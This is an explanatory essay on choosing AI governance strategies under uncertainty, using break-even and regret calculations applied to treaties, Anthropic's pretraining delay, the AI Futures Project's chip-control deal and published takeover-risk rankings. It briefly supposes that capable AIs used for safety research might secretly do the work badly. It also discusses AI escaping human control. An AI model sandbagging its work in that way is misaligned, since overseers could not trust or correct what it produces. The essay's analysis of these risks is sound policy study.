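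The likelihood of success is the chance that a plan works as its supporters intend, which is 80 percent for the bridge. Expected value is the average result, weighted by how likely each outcome is, and the bridge does better on this too. Robustness is how well a plan does across different conditions, including ones where its assumptions fail, and the ring road is more robust. A plan can be unlikely to succeed and still be robust, as long as people lose little by trying it.

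### Planning without a forecast

In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, some analysts at RAND challenged the modellers there, who ran computer simulations of combat, to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful that insight was.

Robert Lempert and others at RAND later developed robust decision making, in which analysts start with a plan and use such models to look for futures where it would fail. Analysts usually estimate the probability of each possible future and then look for the plan with the best average result. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes running a model on hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions. The analysts work out what the bad results have in common, change the plan and test it again.

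*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early climate policy study by David Robalino and Lempert that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together across 1,611 plausible futures. The combination could beat the tax alone if people had varied preferences and if clean technology either got cheaper with scale or people came to favor it after trying it. The method's last step is to search for futures that would overturn the advice.

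The study scored each policy by its regret, the gap between its result and that of the best policy for the same future. The driver has a regret of 50 minutes if he takes the bridge route and finds it closed, and 20 minutes if he takes the ring road when the bridge is open. Under minimax regret, the choice is the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the ring road. Robust decision making is looser, requiring only that regret be small across a wide range of futures, and the users decide what counts as small.

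### A worked example

Suppose a government can put its effort into a treaty, which is a consensus-dependent plan, or into defences that work without one, which is a disagreement-tolerant plan. The treaty gives a 90 percent chance of safety if the necessary countries agree and 30 percent if they don't. The defences give 60 percent either way. If *p* is the chance of agreement, the treaty is better on average when

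0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) > 0.6,

which means when agreement is more than 50 percent likely.

With the other assumptions unchanged, if failed talks leave a 50 percent chance of safety, the treaty is the better choice when agreement is more than 25 percent likely. If they leave a 10 percent chance, perhaps because the government neglected everything else, agreement has to be more than 62.5 percent likely.

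| Chance of safety if the treaty fails | Treaty is better if agreement is likelier than | Largest regret from choosing the treaty | Largest regret from choosing the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 10 points | 30 points |
| 30 percent | 50 percent | 30 points | 30 points |
| 10 percent | 62.5 percent | 50 points | 30 points |

These numbers are invented, but the formula is general. If a plan gives safety *s* with agreement and *f* without it, and the alternative gives *d* either way, the break-even chance of agreement is (*d* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

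Treaties score poorly under the formula at realistic odds. If a binding ban has about a 10 percent chance, within the range estimated earlier, the treaty beats the defences only if its failure still leaves about a 57 percent chance of safety. At those odds, its supporters also gain more by making failure less dangerous than by making agreement more likely. Starting from the 30 percent case, raising the chance of safety after failure by ten points adds nine points to the average, while doubling the chance of agreement adds six.

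Minimax regret needs no estimate of *p*, but this is also a weakness, because with two possible futures it always picks the plan that would be better if they were equally likely. In the table's top row it picks the treaty, even for someone who is sure that agreement has only a 10 percent chance, which makes the defences safer on average. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related doubt about robust decision making. Counting the futures in which a plan does well may implicitly treat each future as equally likely, although the method's supporters distrust such probabilities. A plan can also have low regret and still be terrible if the alternatives are no better.

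The method is more useful for improving plans than for choosing between two fixed ones. Suppose the government negotiates while also building most of the defences, which gives 80 percent safety with an agreement and 55 percent without. This mixed plan's largest regret is only ten points. An official who thinks agreement is 60 percent likely will prefer it to either of the other plans. A colleague who puts the chance at 10 percent will prefer the defences alone, but by only 2.5 points, so the two can agree on the mixed plan while still disagreeing about China.

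### A deal that expects to break

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a detailed proposal that treats its own failure as a serious possibility. It tells a story of how the United States could handle AI well. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a deal among all the major powers, so that superintelligence arrives over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

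Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, explains how the deal would work between governments that expect each other to cheat. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips, of which the project estimates they could find 98.5 percent, and move them into data centres that both could inspect. Companies would then keep improving their models up to a shared limit, which the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments would stop raising the limit at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those AIs, under heavy guard, to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

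They would keep moving because the deal will probably not last. Russia suspended the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The hidden chips set another deadline, since the project calculates that a secret effort would need more than ten years to produce a decisive weapon with them. Cheaper training will also eventually make monitoring impossible.

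*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* describes modelling in which the deal has about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or badly degrading before 2040, and a covert project has about a 10 percent chance of producing AI better than top human experts, undetected, by the same date. If the deal starts in 2030 and the risk of breakdown is constant, that risk is about 6.7 percent a year. The deal would then have a 71 percent chance of lasting five years and a 3 percent chance of lasting fifty. A plan that needs the deal for at most a decade is therefore far safer than one that needs it for half a century.

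But a collapse in 2038 might be worse than one in 2031, because the companies would by then have AIs as able as the best humans and many more chips to run them on. A strict halt that collapsed would leave weaker AIs behind, though perhaps also less knowledge of how to control strong ones. The choice between the two plans depends on whether safety research would advance faster than AI's abilities under a shared ceiling. Plan A's supporters think it would, because they expect highly capable AIs to do most of the research, but the years would be wasted if those AIs secretly did the work badly.

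A failed halt would also do harm. Scher and colleagues accept that under the MIRI agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. If China left after five years, the United States would not regain its lead or the secrecy of anything leaked. An agreement is less risky to try if its early steps are reversible, which is a good reason to begin with joint testing and chip registers and surrender equipment later.

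### What half a plan achieves

Anthropic's delay in training its next model is an example of a very small partial plan. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei revealed that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei writes that no incident prompted it, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

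The delay appears to have a tiny effect on the race. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its staff can keep finding better methods and use them when training starts.

Slowing AI development worldwide by two or three days is a small gain for a six-week delay, but Anthropic can also use the six weeks to protect one particular model from theft, whatever its rivals do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Other companies may also learn from the delay that a leading developer can pause and survive, but nobody can measure that effect yet.

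Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland estimates a delay of about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

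The waits add up because each model helps to build the next, but they do so slowly because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's. Still, both estimates are far below the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and wants to stop the car. He had thought that Amodei wanted to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer.

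Larger partial agreements would achieve more. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would cause a delay of months, and an American-Chinese pause a delay of years. A halt therefore loses its benefits gradually as countries drop out, at least while the cautious countries are ahead. Moral trade depends even less on wide participation, since two groups that strike a bargain both gain even if nobody else trades.

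A partly implemented deterrence plan may be worse than none, because a government that can attack a rival's data centres but can't see inside them may act on a false alarm. Efforts to improve people's morals can do a lot of good without making the least careful AI developer any more careful.

### Tools that outlast the talks

Some of the work that goes into a treaty is useful even if nobody signs it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI argue for an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world halt dangerous AI if it chose to. Governments could build it without committing to a halt. They wouldn't have to agree about the risk of losing control of AI, since the Off Switch would also help them keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

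The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much the same thing. One signatory, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote that people should build the tools "before we need them". This argument is strong because the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, by Astral Codex Ten's estimate. If an accident frightened governments into cooperating for only twelve months, the fear would probably fade before the equipment was ready, even if engineers began work on the day of the accident.

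A tool is most likely to stay useful if one government can use it alone. The United States could use a register of large chip clusters to enforce its own laws and export controls, whatever China did. Tests for dangerous abilities would also help any regulator. Inspectors stationed in Chinese data centres would be useful only until China sent them home, although what they had learned would still be useful.

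An incident channel needs the cooperation of two governments, but it may be more useful if treaty talks fail. If a fire destroyed a Chinese data centre while China and the United States were threatening to sabotage each other's projects, a quick American message denying responsibility, with evidence, might prevent a reprisal. The danger is that officials come to rely on the channel and a rival uses it to lie.

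These tools can also do harm. A complete list of data centres would help anyone planning to attack them. Barnett and Scher accept that a government could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, and suggest that several countries should control it together. Joint control makes abuse harder, but it also makes the switch partly dependent on an agreement between countries again.

### How one plan changes another's chances

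Governments can pursue several plans at once, but the plans affect one another. A country that prepares to win a race gives its rivals a reason to race, and may also give them a reason to negotiate.

The Cold War provides examples of both. In 1979 NATO announced that it would place new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and offered to negotiate limits on them and on similar Soviet missiles. When the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. But in 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The American missiles gave the Soviet Union something to gain from a deal, though Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 may have mattered more.

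In October 1986, at Reykjavik, Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan came close to agreeing on much deeper nuclear cuts. They failed because Reagan would not confine his planned missile defences to the laboratory. The United States would bargain away its missiles in Europe but not the defences. Preparations seem to help negotiations when the other side can end them by agreeing, and to obstruct negotiations otherwise.

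By that test, American chip controls would be more useful in talks if the United States were willing to relax them, but Amodei opposes doing so. Some other preparations threaten nobody. For example, better protection against engineered diseases would make it less dangerous for the United States to fail to reach a deal, without giving China a new reason to race.

The break-even method can show how much a fallback can reduce the chance of agreement before it stops being worthwhile. Suppose agreement has a 40 percent chance, and safety is 90 percent likely with it and 30 percent likely without it. The overall chance of safety is then 54 percent. Now suppose that preparing for rivalry as a fallback raises the chance of safety without agreement to 50 percent, but makes agreement less likely. The preparation still improves the overall chance of safety if the chance of agreement stays above 10 percent.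 If agreement was unlikely to begin with, the case for a fallback is stronger because there is less chance of agreement to lose.

The order of the plans matters too. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as they could without losing. This sequence keeps a fallback ready without opening with a threat. But if the American lead is only six to twelve months, a long pause would use up the advantage the fallback depends on, so the talks would need a deadline.

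In *AI 2040*, the international deal comes before serious domestic rules, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that in reality it may be good to start at home. An American law would slow American companies even if talks failed. It would also be better evidence of good faith than a speech, because the United States would be giving something up. Amodei, who favours such a law, still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If many American leaders share that view, Chinese officials have little reason to expect that the first step in Lifland's sequence will happen.

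### Two published rankings

Two comparisons from 2025 rank strategies partly by how much cooperation they need. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* that October. He considers what people could do at different levels of political will. He roughly estimates how likely each level is and how likely a takeover by misaligned AI would be at that level.

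| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety | Chance of this much will | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major powers, through a strong international agreement | About ten years | 5 percent | 7 percent |
| B | The US government, which makes protecting the American lead a top priority | One to three years | 10 percent | 13 percent |
| C | The leading company, which spends much of its lead on safety | Two to nine months | 25 percent | 20 percent |
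| D | Ten to thirty worried people inside the leading company | Very little | 45 percent | 45 percent |

In the remaining 15 percent of cases, almost nobody in a position to help is trying, and he puts the risk at 75 percent. Together these figures give a takeover risk of about 38 percent.

On Greenblatt's numbers, more cooperation is safer at every level, but most of the improvement comes well before a treaty. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C would cut the total risk by 2.5 points, while moving ten from Plan B to Plan A would cut it by only 0.6. Someone with influence inside a careless company might therefore do more good there than by campaigning to turn a strong American policy into an international one. This assumes that political will itself lowers the risk. If companies take safety more seriously in worlds where safety is easier to achieve, the difference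 in risk between plans overstates what persuasion can do.

The small gap between A and B also depends on how hard the technical problem is. If safety requires many years of slowdown, as Lifland thinks, Plan B would not provide enough time. If it requires decades, as Scher and colleagues think it could, Plan A would not either. But if Amodei is right that careful choices could make the risks very small without a pause, Plan C might be nearly enough.

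Barnett and Scher make the other comparison in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which rates four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries build the Off Switch and later use it to halt development. In the second, the United States runs a national project to build superintelligence first and then controls everyone else's AI. In the third, called "light touch," governments leave companies largely alone. In the fourth, threats of sabotage hold development back.

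| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher prefer the halt and call the other three "reckless and dangerous". They rank the plans this way because they believe that AI built soon with present methods would escape human control by default, and that solving this problem may take decades. They refer readers elsewhere for most of the argument. A reader who thought loss of control unlikely would give less weight to the column where the halt has its clearest advantage, and more to the medical and economic benefits that the halt would delay.

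*We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the halt compares well because it depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. Barnett and Scher list seven difficult tasks for a US national project, including keeping its lead, avoiding war and preventing a power grab at home. If each task had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the project would have a 21 percent chance of managing all seven. But a plan with few conditions can still be unlikely to work if one of them is very hard to meet. If the halt needed only one condition, with a 10 percent chance of being met, the national project would be more likely to succeed.

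The ratings also describe how dangerous each scenario is once the world is in it, and leave out much of the danger of getting there. A world that had peacefully agreed to stop might well have a low risk of war, but trying to create that world could be much riskier, since MIRI's later draft lets members attack a project that ignores sanctions. The rating for deterrence already includes the danger of its threats, because they are part of the scenario. A fairer table would rate attempts to bring about each scenario, including attempts at a halt that fail.

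Barnett and Scher's discussion of how one scenario can lead to another is more useful than the ratings. Rivals who threaten sabotage may eventually find it safer to let in inspectors than to rely on spies. A national project might discover that its methods were too dangerous and turn to negotiation. So a government that starts with the wrong plan can still reach a better one, provided the first plan hasn't started a war or produced something the government can't control.

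### A checklist for new proposals

These checks help to show what follows if a plan fails, and apply equally to plans that expect disagreement to continue.

1. Remove the agreement from the plan and estimate how safe people would be. Compare that with how safe they would have been if nobody had tried.
2. Work out the break-even chance of agreement. If it is 40 percent and even the plan's supporters expect 15, they need a different plan or a softer failure.
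3. Estimate what half the plan would achieve, in months of delay or in some other unit that other plans can share. A six-week pause at one company and a six-week delay to dangerous AI are very different things.
4. List the parts that one government or company could use by itself, and build those first.
5. Ask how a rival would react to the preparations, and what it could do to make them stop.
6. Judge every plan as an attempt. Comparing a treaty that works with a deterrent that fails, or the other way round, settles nothing.
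7. Choose in advance a date and a visible sign for changing course, such as no inspectors in any large data centre by the end of 2028, and name the person who will have to act on it.
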